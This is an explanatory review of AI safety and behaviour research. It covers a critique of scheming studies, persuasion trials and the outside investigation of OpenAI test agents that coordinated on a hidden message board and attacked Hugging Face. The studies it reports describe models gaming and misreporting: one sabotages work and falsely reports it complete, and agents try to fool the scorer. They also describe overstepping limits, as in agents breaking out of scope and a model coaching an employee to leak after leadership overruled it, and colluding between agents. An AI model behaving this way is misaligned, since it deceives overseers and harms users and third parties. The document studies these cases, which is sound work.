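*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) is a critique of studies like these by twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and such moments convinced many scientists that apes could learn language. Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace found that the trainers were unwittingly cueing the signs and that Nim mostly strung together words for what he wanted until he got it.

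Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in scheming research, including its reliance on anecdotes. Their example is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the site TaskRabbit and lied to them to get past a CAPTCHA. A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, which the model could not do. Summerfield and colleagues want every striking example to come with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a clear description of the circumstances.

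Lynch and colleagues report counts, intervals and complete transcripts for sabotage, tampering and leaks. They offer only a handful of transcripts for the fourth failure in their study, in which a model coaches an employee to blow the whistle. That behaviour consists of many individually reasonable messages, and they had no reliable way to score it.

The critics also object to missing controls, because any lapse looks like a finding if researchers compare a model only with perfect behaviour. They give the example of a model that is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. The model might waver between the two, which nobody would call a threat to humanity, but the critics consider some shutdown experiments formally equivalent. The mislabelling experiment in the 2026 study answers this objection well because it keeps the transcripts fixed and changes only the stated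 use of the label. Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% when the researchers reversed the consequence.

The pipeline scenario has no such control, although one would have been easy to add. In the fictional project, the team had earlier removed representations of violence and deception. The researchers could have run that version too, to see whether Gemini sabotages only work it objects to. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes a similar check on a whistleblowing test. The model Kimi K2.5 reported its employer in 65% of runs when a file described surveillance, and in none when the file was harmless.

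How much a missing control matters depends on the claim. One clear violation is enough to refute the statement that a model always follows its developer's rules, and a developer looking for faults before release needs no comparison group. A claim about what the model tends to do, or why, does need a comparison group. The dessert example also leaves out the most important part of Gemini's behaviour, which is that it reported the abandoned task as complete. Conflicting instructions can explain why a model abandons a task, but not the false report.

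A third complaint is that researchers have no agreed theory of what would count as scheming. If a scenario rewards an unethical act and blocks the alternatives, the model may just be following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues say this of the blackmail study, whose supplementary material describes a story that closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Anthropic disclosed that condition, writing in a passage quoted by TechTalks that models misbehaved "when these behaviors were necessary to pursue their goals". The 2026 study defines what it is testing more clearly, because it separates harmful obedience from action against the user and assesses in each case whether the model had noticed the harm. Its whistleblowing scenario is still open to the same objection, since the model's instructions included "do the right thing, even when it's hard".

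The last complaint concerns words such as "pretend" and "willing", which attribute beliefs and desires to a model. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose conduct as a gangster on stage does not predict how the actor will behave at home. One answer is that customers always deal with a character, the assistant, so they care about how that character behaves. Kutasov and colleagues' finding about names supports both sides. Sonnet 4 behaved differently as another character, which fits the actor comparison, but it misbehaved at a high rate under the name Claude too.

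Deception is hard to define without referring to what the deceiver knows. The critics accept the word if a model misleads someone while privately keeping an accurate account of the facts. Gemini's main transcript comes close to this. Gemini used its reasoning to plan the change, left the change out of its report, and described it correctly when the project lead asked. Lynch and colleagues' statement that Opus 4.5's hidden reasoning showed "real moral conflict" has less support, because it rests on a summary of that reasoning.

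Summerfield and colleagues reject the argument that catastrophic risks justify acting on weaker evidence. They say that researchers who adjust their standards to the stakes will lose credibility, which would damage the whole field. But they concede that AI, unlike chimpanzees, improves every few months, so a study delayed to include every possible control may come too late to be useful.

### The simulated chief executive in the press

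A week after the 2026 study appeared, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported the study's whistleblowing case in *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026), under a headline saying that Claude had disobeyed Anthropic's chief executive "in simulations". In the transcript, Opus 4.5 works under the name Atlas for a fictional Anthropic safety team. The company is about to announce that a new model resists a certain kind of manipulation at 150 examples, but Atlas finds an older result in which the model failed at 15. Atlas raises this with the company's leadership, is told that the release will go ahead, and accepts the decision. Then the head of evaluations resigns and the files disappear.

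Atlas tries to email outside auditors, but the system blocks the message. Atlas then gives a junior researcher, Jenny, a link to the evidence and lists ways a person could get it to outsiders. When she asks for help with the wording, Atlas drafts a question for a channel shared with other AI companies, worded to look like ordinary curiosity about methods, and she posts it.

The Bureau's reporter found in the transcripts that the person who overruled Atlas was a fictional version of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic's 14,000-word post mentions only "leadership". The Bureau's article makes clear that the researchers constructed the events. It also quotes Maury Shenk of the company Ordinary Wisdom, who says that such scenarios can be set up to produce a particular outcome and that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to call language models dangerous.

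However, the article doesn't mention that it describes a single transcript, or that Opus 4.5 leaked nothing in the 20 runs of the scenario's later version. It leaves out that Jenny approached Atlas several times on her own initiative, and that Atlas told her it was not asking her to be a whistleblower. It also doesn't cover newer models, whose record is mixed. In one run, Opus 4.7 refused to give Jenny a record of what it had seen, because that would be using her to continue a dispute it had agreed to drop. But Opus 4.7 itself leaked to outsiders in 3 of 20 runs, more than any other model.

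The alarming phrase in the headline came from Lynch, the lead researcher, who told the Bureau that the case was "clearly an example of AI out of control". The study, however, calls Claude's constitution ambiguous on the point and considers Atlas's internal complaints reasonable. Summerfield and colleagues had warned that journalists would drop researchers' caveats, but here the lead researcher's own summary was stronger than the study. Nobody has measured how often a model would coach an employee in this way.

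## Studies of people using the models

Another model played Jenny, the researcher whom Atlas coached, so that scenario gives no evidence of how a real person would have responded. Researchers study real people mainly through randomised trials and analyses of usage records. In a trial, they assign people by chance to different versions of a model and compare the outcomes. This can identify causes, but under conditions that the researchers created. In an analysis of usage records, they look for patterns in ordinary customers' stored conversations. These records show what people do with a model, but not what they would have thought or done without it.

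### Fifty analysts and an agent with a hidden preference

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin that tested whether experts still make the important decisions when an agent does the work. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They then recommended either extending or ending an advisory programme for farmers.

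Participants had to make four choices, each between two defensible options, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*. For example, they could measure crop yield by area or by operating cost, and weight all farms equally or by production. For each participant and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. According to a German account, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a hidden prompt told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it.

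Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The baseline for this figure is 50%, because an analyst who ignored the agent completely would still match a coin flip half the time. The researchers' registered measure is the difference between how often people chose an option when the agent favoured it and when it favoured the alternative. That difference was 72 points, which is the same result in another form. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, then

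share that matches the agent = share the agent decides + ½ × the rest

and 0.86 is 0.72 plus half of 0.28.

The 72-point difference is between two agents with opposite assigned preferences. If both preferences had equally strong effects, each agent would differ from a neutral one by only 36 points. But ordinary users do not get a neutral agent. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it picked the same five options (the four choices and the recommendation) in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. A profession that relied on one model could therefore drift towards one set of methods without anyone planning it.

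Fifty people are enough for the main result. If each person's four choices were independent, there would be 200 observations and the Wilson interval would be 81% to 90%. If each person either always or never followed the agent, there would in effect be only 50 observations, and the interval would widen to 74% to 93%, which is still far above 50%.

Each person gave only one final recommendation, and the sample is too small to settle how the agent's preference affected it. The estimated shift was 17 points (p = 0.069). If the test was two-sided, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 35 points, and the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 26 points or larger. The researchers warn against treating this result as reassurance. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four earlier preferences alone predicted 82% of recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing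 the more common one, a difference of about ten people out of 50. This suggests that an agent can steer a person's conclusion by influencing the steps that lead to it, but a larger trial would have to confirm this.

When participants justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. KIberblick's headline overstates this result by concluding that experts follow the agent without noticing. People asked to justify a method usually give reasons for it rather than say who suggested it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. None of the 50 participants suspected that the agent had an assigned preference, but with a sample that small, the true share of suspicious users could be as high as 7%.

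Many participants may have had no opinion for the agent to override. In 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The better evidence of influence is that 60% of the people who had already taken a side switched when the agent disagreed with them. KIberblick compares the pattern to anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by the first figure or proposal, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974. A confident colleague who spoke first might have had a similar effect. The trial compares one preference with another and does not compare an agent with a colleague, so it does not show that experts defer to AI more than they would to a person.

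The researchers acknowledge that they told the agent to take a side and used a single task with synthetic data, and that participants knew the method but not the subject. Nearly a third of participants had at most two years' experience in analysis. The instruction and the unfamiliar subject probably increased the effect. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The agent's arguments were honest, but it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

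### How a model classifies conversations that no one reads

AI companies store far more conversations than people could read, and many of these conversations are private. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore use language models to read them and output only labels or summaries.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, wrote 25 classifiers. Each prompts a model to answer one question, such as whether the assistant called the user by a pet name, with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Five cover broad themes such as loneliness and dependence. The software runs the narrower classifiers only if a relevant broad one returns "yes". This saves a great deal of computation, but if the broad classifiers miss a lonely conversation, it automatically counts as "no" on the narrower ones. The software keeps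 the labels and a user identifier, but does not store the text for the study.

*Clio* (2024) introduced Anthropic's system, which works without a list of questions. A model summarises each conversation, for instance by what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. The software then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside paper on extracting private information from the system's output, describes two further safeguards. The system discards groups with few users or conversations, for example fewer than 50, and another model grades each description for privacy from 1 to 5. Discarding small groups protects individuals but can also hide rare behaviour. For example, 40 alarming conversations of the same kind in a sample of a million might never appear in the results.

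The same labels can produce very different percentages, depending on how researchers count them. Suppose one user has 100 conversations, of which 50 show signs of loneliness, and nine other users have 10 conversations each, none of which do. Then 26% of conversations show signs of loneliness, 10% of users have at least one such conversation, and the average of the users' individual shares is 5%. Phang and colleagues report the third kind of figure, averaging users' shares within a group. That average can be the same whether a few users show signs of loneliness often or many do occasionally, so they also look at how the shares are spread across users.

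OpenAI has published its classifier prompts, so outsiders can run them on other conversations and compare the labels with those of human readers. But a classifier's accuracy depends on the conversations it labels, and OpenAI validated its classifiers only on a small set of internal examples. Without OpenAI's logs, outsiders cannot draw a new sample, rerun the classifiers on it, or find cases the classifiers missed.

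### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million English conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of the mode's users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Signs of emotional use were more common among the power users on every classifier, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs.

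These rates do not describe ChatGPT's users as a whole, who numbered more than 400 million a week at the time. In a preliminary set of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers returned "yes" three to ten times as often for voice conversations as for text ones. People who talk to a chatbot aloud may differ from those who type, or speaking may lead to more personal conversation, and usage records alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

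The researchers also surveyed 4,076 people from the two groups. Their answers differed only slightly, and a minority in both groups considered ChatGPT a friend. But the survey was an optional pop-up on the website, so it missed people who used ChatGPT only on their phones, where Advanced Voice Mode was at first exclusively available.

The project included a randomised trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports in full. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT with different models and instructions, and the researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The heaviest users showed more signs of dependence, as they did in the usage records. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because even in the trial participants chose how much to use ChatGPT. Heavy use may make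 people dependent, but it may also be more common among people already prone to dependence.

A similar problem affects the finding that voice models were associated with better well-being once the researchers controlled for time spent. They assigned voice or text at random, but the assignment may have changed how long people talked. If voice encouraged lonely participants in particular to talk for longer, voice and text users who spent the same amount of time would differ in how lonely they were at the start. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text avoids this problem. Phang and colleagues call the overall effect of voice "highly nuanced".

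### Conversations that may weaken a user's judgment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could leave someone less able to judge or act for themselves. In some conversations, Claude endorsed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, or passed definitive moral judgment on someone it knew only from the user's account. In others, it wrote complete personal messages that users appeared to send word for word.

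Severe forms occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or under 1,500 in this sample. Rates were much higher when people discussed relationships or lifestyle, so the average understates the risk for people who mainly use Claude for these subjects. The percentage is also of conversations, not users, and it counts potential harm. A transcript can show that Claude wrote a message to a user's partner, but not whether the user regretted sending it. Classifier errors could also inflate the count, since wrongly flagging one conversation in 2,000 would produce about 750 false cases.

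Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowerment potential increased over time and that users rated conversations with this potential more highly. The increase could come from changes in the model, in its users or in what they discuss. The ratings are more troubling for a developer, because training models to maximise approval could encourage disempowering behaviour.

### Persuasion experiments by outside researchers

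Researchers can study persuasion without a developer's logs, because they can recruit people and reach most models through public interfaces. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In most of their experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model or a person without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

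Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI moved opinion by about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. They moved it 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters. The debaters, who included four former world champions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Some returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but they still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI did.

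The models' main advantage was volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models lost their advantage over the coached debaters. They then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. In a final experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

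*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from the same four companies in experiments with 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive. Anthropic's trial with analysts used only Claude, so another company's agent might have had less influence.

Unlike these experiments, which pay people to sit through a political argument, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After giving participants four weeks to get used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income,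 a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), and one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On the researchers' three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

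Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on those it did reach by dividing the overall effect by the increase in the share of people who received a persuasive message:

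effect on those reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This assumes the hidden instruction had no effect on anyone else. The result is twice the overall effect but only a fifth of 0.36, so rarity explains only part of the gap. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words naming basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing probably explains some of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many people had last seen a hidden argument weeks before. Among those who had an opening for one within 24 hours of the final survey, the effect on people reached was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. That estimate is tentative because participants' own behaviour determined who was in the subgroup. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the models' effect faded rapidly, from 12.9 points to 1.9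 when they contacted participants again five to ten months later. The open conversation's 21-point effect would therefore probably shrink too.

Tadepalli (2026) had argued a week earlier, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, that the persuasive power found in studies has not carried over to the real world. The field experiment supports the idea of a large gap. However, the absence of visible cases is weak evidence of no effect, because a one-point shift could decide a close election and still go unnoticed without a control group.

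### Comparing the results

The studies all report effects in points, but the points measure different things.

| Comparison | Unit | Effect | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent favours one option or the other | Share of decisions | 72 | During the task |
| Hidden arguments or an ordinary chatbot | Share of people in favour | 1 | After eight weeks |
| One open argument or a neutral chat | Share of people in favour | 21 | Immediately |
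| AI persuader or a neutral chat | Position on a 0–100 scale | 12.9 | Immediately |
| AI persuader or a neutral chat | Position on a 0–100 scale | 1.9 | After 5 to 10 months |
| AI fundraiser or a neutral chat | Pence given out of £1 | 21.3 | Immediately |

Anthropic and Velez and colleagues each gave a model a hidden instruction to favour one side. Anthropic found an effect of 72 points, and Velez and colleagues found an effect of 1 point. Halving Anthropic's figure to allow for its two opposing agents still leaves 36 points. Anthropic's analysts could not finish their task without settling the questions on which the agent favoured a side, and many had no view of their own. The voters in the other study mostly talked with the chatbot about something else, and it argued against an opinion they already held. Staff who work with an agent are in a position closer to the analysts', so the small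 effect on voters gives little reassurance to an employer who relies on staff to check an agent's choices.

The two studies' results also seem to conflict on whether people notice. None of Anthropic's analysts suspected an assigned preference, while voters whose chatbot had the hidden instruction rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them. The increase was about 0.13 standard deviations, which took around 2,000 people to detect and would almost certainly have been missed in a trial of 50.

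Developer and outside figures agree on how seldom politics comes up. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' own platform, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterm elections. The two groups of users differ, and one was paid to take part, so the comparison does not verify Anthropic's count. But Anthropic does not control the platform's logs, so the similar figure makes a large error in Anthropic's count less likely.

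### Preregistration, ethics review and academic authors

Preregistration means publishing the planned measures and analyses before collecting data, so that researchers can't pick whichever result looks best afterwards. Velez and colleagues preregistered their experiment, and Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four of theirs. But some of the best-known results were not part of those plans. Velez and colleagues calculated the figures of 1 and 21 points afterwards to make their results easier to grasp, and the follow-up that found fading persuasion was not preregistered either.

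Anthropic's researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 of the 50 analysts had started. If they had seen early results, they could have chosen measures to fit those results. That could hardly produce a 72-point effect, but it would matter for a borderline one. They also reported two registered effects that were not statistically significant: the 17-point effect on the recommendation, and a 23-point effect on recommending a policy that conflicted with the analyst's own estimate (p = 0.11).

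An ethics board checks consent, risk and any deception of participants, but not the statistics. Boards approved the MIT and OpenAI trial and the Oxford experiments, while Yale and Columbia reviewed the field experiment and judged it exempt from full review. KIberblick's account of Anthropic's trial mentions the registration but no ethics review, although the researchers concealed the agent's instructions from participants. Individual consent is impractical for analyses of usage records from millions of people. Phang and colleagues report board approval for their trial and rely on automated processing to protect the users whose conversations they classified.

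Academic co-authors have a reputation and a career outside the company, which gives them a reason to object to misleading claims. The ChatGPT study has eleven authors, seven of whom work at the MIT Media Lab. The analyst trial has three, of whom two work at Anthropic and the third was on its fellowship programme. The field experiment had only academic authors and a grant from Coefficient Giving. Academic co-authors can check more if they see the underlying data rather than only the company's labels.

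Outside researchers withhold data too. Hackenburg and colleagues have released their code and enough data to reproduce their results, but only 24 of nearly 19,000 transcripts. AISI's policy forbids sharing the rest, because the transcripts often contain personal information and could help someone train a more persuasive model. Readers can redo the statistics, but for nearly all the conversations they have to trust the software that counted and fact-checked the claims.

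## Incident reports and the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Incident reports, unlike planned trials, start from something that has already gone wrong. Investigators have to work out what the agents did, and why, from records that usually belong to the developer. The most closely studied incident so far is a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets, by agents that OpenAI was testing.

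### What happened

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, to measure the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag, as proof. Some of the exercises are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents without the safeguards it uses in its products, and meant each to work alone.

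All the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. On 8 July some of them began using it to leave one another messages. Agents also got onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, while following up an alert about its own systems, OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its agents, and it said so publicly a day later.

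### Three accounts of one attack

Hugging Face, the victim, published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July and a longer post-mortem at the end of the month. Its staff could see what reached their servers, and they recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. They reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They first tried to sort the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on their own machines.

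OpenAI was slower to release details. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page report with the little that OpenAI had released by late July. OpenAI gave more details at the Black Hat security conference in early August and published a 37-page technical report on 26 August.

Three outside researchers published the 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

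| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Its own logs and some of the agents' | Its own logs, the agents' reasoning and training records | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning, and the message board |
| Period | 9 to 13 July | May to late July | Mainly 7 to 13 July |
| Attackers | "The agent" | Agents on two models, mostly the unreleased one | About 700 agents, some 95% of them on the unreleased model |
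| Motive | To steal the test solutions | To find the solutions | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
| Damage | Five customer datasets read, all apparently linked to hacking tests | Commands run on 41 server processes, four private code repositories copied | Outside the agreed scope |

All three accounts describe agents that came from an OpenAI test, acted without human direction and attacked Hugging Face to get a better result. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate findings would be, because Hugging Face took its description of how the agents left OpenAI's test environment from OpenAI's blog post, and OpenAI says the outside investigation informed its report.

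But the two companies confirmed the central fact from separate records. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's logs also contained the name of an OpenAI server.

Hugging Face describes a single agent, while the outside investigators count about 700. To Hugging Face, the attack looked like one campaign spread over many short-lived machines. Only someone with the transcripts could see that hundreds of separate runs, each with its own task, had taken part. Anyone comparing incidents by size therefore needs to know the unit of counting, because this attack could be recorded as one incident, about 700 agents or 17,600 actions.

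### Why the agents attacked

The three accounts differ most on motive, which here means the reason the agents gave in their written reasoning. That reason may not fully explain what they did.

Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, and presented this as an inference. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had offered a similar explanation at Black Hat. OpenAI repeated that explanation in August. It writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online".

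Wijk and colleagues report that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct flag for any exercise without solving it. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would also check their transcripts and fail them for cheating. In most of their later work they tried to fool this scorer, and they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it operated. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks.

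To measure motives, the investigators took the 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour of recruitment and had a model label the reasons each one gave. Of these agents, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' work, so at least 86 mentioned both. Asked to pick one main reason per agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%.

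Most of the agents did write about the motive in OpenAI's explanation, but it was probably not their main one. The labels are weak evidence because the investigators had no time to check them carefully. They also say the two motives were often hard to separate, since a record of another agent's run might contain a solution, a clue about scoring or both.

The order of events is better evidence, because agents that could already produce flags had little use for stolen ones. A full worked solution might still have helped an agent whose exercise was solvable. But few of these agents appear to have had a solvable exercise, since OpenAI reports that 93% of the exercises discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that no model had ever solved.

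OpenAI had reviewed the investigators' text before publication and still gave the older explanation. Its report describes agents trying to trick the grader, but in a separate passage about cheating in general. What a developer should fix depends on which account is right. Keeping answers out of reach can help if agents are after the answers, but not if they are trying to deceive whatever checks their work, an effort that could one day be aimed at people. Both reports found that the attempts at deception in July were aimed at the automated scorer and rarely, if ever, at human reviewers.

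### What OpenAI left out

The most obvious gap is the prompt given to the agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not publish it and did not answer a question about it. ExploitGym comes with standard prompt templates, which a company can use unchanged or rewrite. According to the outside investigators' summary, the agents were told to use only the specified flaw and that other approaches would be graded as a fail.

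The prompt's exact wording could matter a great deal. In the UK AI Security Institute's later exercises with GPT-6 Astra, stating the scope more explicitly nearly eliminated attacks on outside targets. Without seeing the prompt, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the July agents ignored a clear prohibition on leaving the test or had only a vague one to interpret. The transcripts partly answer this, since many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and carried on.

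Forlini also notes that the report contains no code and none of the real messages that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat, only an invented example of one. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), published on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz criticized OpenAI's report for "a distinct lack of self-reflection", especially about decisions and safety culture.

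One episode supports this complaint. On 27 June, eleven days before the July message board appeared, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents had improvised a message board on the same internal service. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the service out. OpenAI then closed the holes it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The company discloses all this and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says the message board and its significance were not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. It does not explain why the responders' finding did not reach them, though it says it is separately reviewing its procedures.

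By contrast, OpenAI is the only source on the model's training. It says it trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In some training tasks, agents earned reward after getting round the limits of their environment, and this behaviour became more common during at least one training run. The model had also trained during a period when an earlier unauthorised message board existed. This account of where the July behaviour came from is plausible and doesn't flatter the company, but no outsider has checked it.

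### How the outside investigation worked

The investigators agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. They expected to spend two days on its premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth.

The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed to the misconduct. Six of these resemble questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI requested the question about ExploitGym and set the dates, 26 June to 13 July.

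All other questions were out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its repairs were adequate. The alert of 27 June fell within the period under investigation, but none of the investigation's questions covered how staff had handled it.

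OpenAI gave the investigators copies of records, and more when they asked, but they could not search its systems themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI says it shut down on 25 July, so they could not do the most informative experiment. That would have been to put the model in the same situation with one thing changed, such as the prompt or the impossible exercises, and see whether it behaved differently.

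The investigators' return visits improved the evidence. At first, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts chosen because they contained signs of the intrusion. That sample showed how attackers behaved but left out agents that read the board and did not take part. For the last visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for any ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the board and found 1,196. On the third visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a label throughout the messages that they had taken for a stage in a project, was part of an agent name. One of the agents using it was handing out work to many of the others.

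### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the main message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% joined in, most soon after they arrived.

Anthropic's August experiments gave agents orders that conflicted with one another's. The agents in this incident had separate tasks and no instructions to interact, yet they divided up the work, appointed coordinators and developed rules for settling conflicts. Some agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts at the test, because the results might help the other agents. The investigators emphasize this willingness to help, but only 21 of the 100 recruits they sampled gave helping other agents as a reason for joining the attack.

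Many agents recognised that they were doing something their task did not allow. A few held back, including one that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a real person under what it regarded as false pretences. Such reservations rarely changed what an agent did. The investigators searched all their transcripts for attempts to alert a human and found none.

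The search for attempts to alert people covered every transcript, while the check on whether agents understood that they were out of bounds covered between 10 and 30. That is enough to show that some agents knew, which the quotations support, but not to establish what share of the 700 did.

### Tracing 100 messages

Wijk and colleagues received records from OpenAI, the company under investigation, and needed a way to tell whether they were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from those sent between 7 and 13 July and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. If OpenAI had withheld the transcripts of a large group of agents, many of the messages would have had no matching action.

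They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts were missing short stretches, so they could read a bit over 90% of that activity.

A sample of 100 is barely large enough to support the higher figure. If the investigators matched every sampled message to an agent in the dataset, the Wilson interval begins at 96.3%, but a single failure would lower that limit to 94.6%. For the second figure, finding 92 of the 100 actions would give an interval from 85% to 96%. Even so, the check makes it very unlikely that a large part of the conversation was missing.

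However, the check starts from messages, so agents that wrote a lot dominate the sample, and covering 95% of messages does not mean covering 95% of agents. An agent that read the board and joined the attack but posted nothing could not appear in the sample. Agents also communicated outside the main board. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the internal service. The investigators found this estimate consistent with their own impression but did not examine it closely.

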